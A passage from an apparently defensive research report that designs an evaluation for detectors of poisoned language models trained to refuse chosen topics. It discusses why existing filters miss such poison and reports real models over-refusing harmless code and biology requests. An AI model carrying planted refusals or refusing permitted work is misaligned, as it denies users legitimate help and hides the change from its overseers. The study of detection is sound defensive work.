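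The last two rows are more surprising because their benchmark included the refused subjects and the developer had trained on it directly. Poisoned examples were about a fifth of the data on sensitive subjects. If the benchmark had the same mix, a model that refused the two subjects and answered everything else would score about 80%, which is close to both results. The overall score would still rise, and only a breakdown by subject would reveal the refusals.

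The 92% and 99.7% probably overstate the poison's effect. The comparison models refused about half of the benchmark's harmless prompts, so they may already have refused many requests about self-harm and drugs. The main results do not include their refusal rate on those two subjects. The study also had no control trained on the same requests with helpful answers. Wu and colleagues trained each model only once, and the models are small. The study is good evidence that a benchmark can miss a targeted refusal, but a less reliable measure of the attack's strength.

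Wu and colleagues also tested two filters on the poisoned data, a useful addition to the single loss filter that Al Mamun and colleagues tried on SAI. A text filter flagged requests to which GPT-2 assigned low probability, and a loss filter flagged responses that were hard to learn. At a false positive rate of at most 5%, the text filter caught none of the poisoned refusals. The AUROC was 0.08 for the text filter and 0.00 for the loss filter.

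The loss filter scored so far below chance that flagging the easiest responses instead of the hardest would have separated the two groups perfectly. Wu and colleagues suggest trying this. It might work less well in practice, because they measured loss after the model had trained on the poison, and genuine refusals are probably easy to learn too. In the SAI test, loss did no better than chance. An evaluation should therefore test such filters in both directions, on data that contains genuine refusals.

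### The models and their controls

The evaluation should test detectors on models in which the trigger and the planted behaviour vary separately, and on several kinds of honest model. Evaluators could then tell why a detector fails.

| Models in the test | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Refuse a topic | Measure recall |
| Refuse after a hidden phrase | Show whether detection depends on a phrase |
| Criticise a topic but answer | Show whether refusals are harder to detect than opinions |
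| Matched controls that answer questions on the topic well | Measure false positives and reveal detectors that react to the topic itself |
| Honest models that are cautious about everything | Reveal detectors that only measure how often a model refuses |
| Honest models with authorised limits | Show which alarms require a check against the developer's policy |

The matched controls have to be trained on the same questions as the poisoned models. Hughes and colleagues trained a clean control for every configuration in their benchmark, but for the attack targeting Elon Musk, the control's training questions were not about him. A detector could tell those two models apart just by detecting that one was trained on questions about Musk. Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls are better because they were trained on the same prompts as the poisoned models, with normal answers.

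An evaluation should report the measured refusal rate of each poisoned model, since the same poisoning method can work on one model and fail on another. In Hughes and colleagues' benchmark, the strongest backdoors for general negativity worked on 71% to 85% of prompts at four model sizes, but on only 5% and 8% at the other two.

A reasonable design would have 100 topics, three amounts of poison and two base models, giving 600 poisoned models, each with a matched control. The topics should range from a whole party or profession to a single policy, and the amounts from about 20 to 1,000 examples. Repeating part of the test with ten times as much clean data would show whether the number of poisoned refusals matters more than their share of the data.

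Half of the topics should stay hidden from anyone building a detector. Ideally the testers would hold out whole categories, so that nobody could develop a detector on one party and test it on another. A detector that learns from 50 topics, rather than from one as in the SAI tests, would have a much better chance of finding what unwarranted refusals have in common.

The refused questions must also differ from the answered ones in more than subject. A useful check is to label the subject of every prompt, as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) did with a language model for 11 categories of refusal. No subject accounted for more than 12% of the prompts, and politics and law appeared in all 11 categories, so subject alone could not explain the differences it found between categories.

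Testing small models would take a moderate amount of computing time. Each combination of task, scenario and model in the BenchDoor study took about two hours on A100 processors, so 1,200 models of that size might take around 2,400 hours. The testers could then repeat a smaller version of the evaluation on current large open models such as GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 Ultra.

### Authorised limits

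A hospital may want its assistant to answer medical questions and decline legal ones. Training it to do this looks much like poisoning it, and an attacker who used the same data could produce an identical model. A detector can find that refusals have shifted towards legal questions, but the weights and replies don't show who approved the change. *Position* (2026) similarly warns that alignment research also helps censors, noting that the training that keeps bomb-making instructions from users can keep historical facts or political opinions from them too.

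Some unpoisoned models already have gaps in refusal rates between topics as large as those in the SAI experiments. In *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models simulate environments in text, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 374 of 526 items about code (71%) but only 11 of 334 items about games (3%). The cause was Anthropic's safeguards against cyberattacks, a set of safety classifiers that Anthropic deliberately makes cautious and that can also block harmless work. A detector that flagged this gap would have found a real difference in how the system treats code, but classifying it as poisoning would be a false positive.

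Other models that have not been tampered with refuse more than their developers probably want. In *RefusalBench*, Kimi K2.6 refused 92% of harmless biology requests and 95% of those with a possible harmful use, so it hardly distinguished between them. The test should include such models too, because their excess refusals reflect neither an attack nor a carefully drawn limit.

Testers should score detection and authorisation separately. The detector would identify the topics on which refusals have shifted, and a person would compare them with a list of limits that the developer wrote before the test. For a hospital assistant with a limit on legal questions, the correct result is a shift on that topic that matches the list. The same shift in a general chatbot with no such limit would need an explanation.

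Paired prompts are still useful where a limit is authorised, because the model should apply it equally. If the assistant declined legal questions only from South Asian patients, the list would not authorise that discrimination, even though it includes the topic. A few models in the test should have this kind of fault.

### False alarms

A detector that looks accurate in a balanced test can be wrong about most of the adapters it flags in practice, when few are poisoned. If a website checks 1,000 adapters, of which 1% are poisoned, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would flag about 9 poisoned adapters and 50 clean ones.

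| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 poisoned adapters | 9 | 1 |
| 990 clean adapters | About 50 | About 940 |

Of about 59 alarms, nine are correct, or 15%. The website could not reasonably delete every flagged adapter, but it could examine them further. If a follow-up test with paired prompts caught 80% of the poisoned adapters and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones, about ten alarms would remain, and roughly three-quarters would be correct. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but both would probably wrongly flag an adapter with an authorised limit.

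For half of the original alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.9%. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean models with no false alarms. The design with 600 controls leaves 300 on the hidden topics, which is just enough.

The testers should fix each detector's threshold before they open the hidden half of the set. They should also report AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

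### Levels of access

An evaluation should state what the defender had access to, because the results mean little without that information. It should not put a method that reads the training data in the same table as one that can only chat with the model.

| Access | A defender in this position | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer | Review every refusal in the data |
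| Weights and the base model | Someone who downloads an adapter | Ask both models the same questions |
| Weights only | Someone who downloads a whole model | Ask paired questions and prefill replies |
| Replies only | A customer of a commercial service | Ask paired questions |

The last column gives a simple method that each detector should beat when both use the same number of prompts or the same computing time. A complicated detector may still be worthwhile if it finds topics missing from the defender's list of subjects to ask about. Testers could measure this by leaving some of the planted topics off that list.

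Tests of commercial services also need to record which part of the service refused. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* distinguishes a filter on the request, the model's own refusal and a filter on the finished reply. On the hardest part of OR-Bench, a filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. Counting all of these as the model's refusals would misattribute nearly three-quarters of them. Someone who tested only a model's downloaded weights could miss a targeted refusal that a company had added through a filter.
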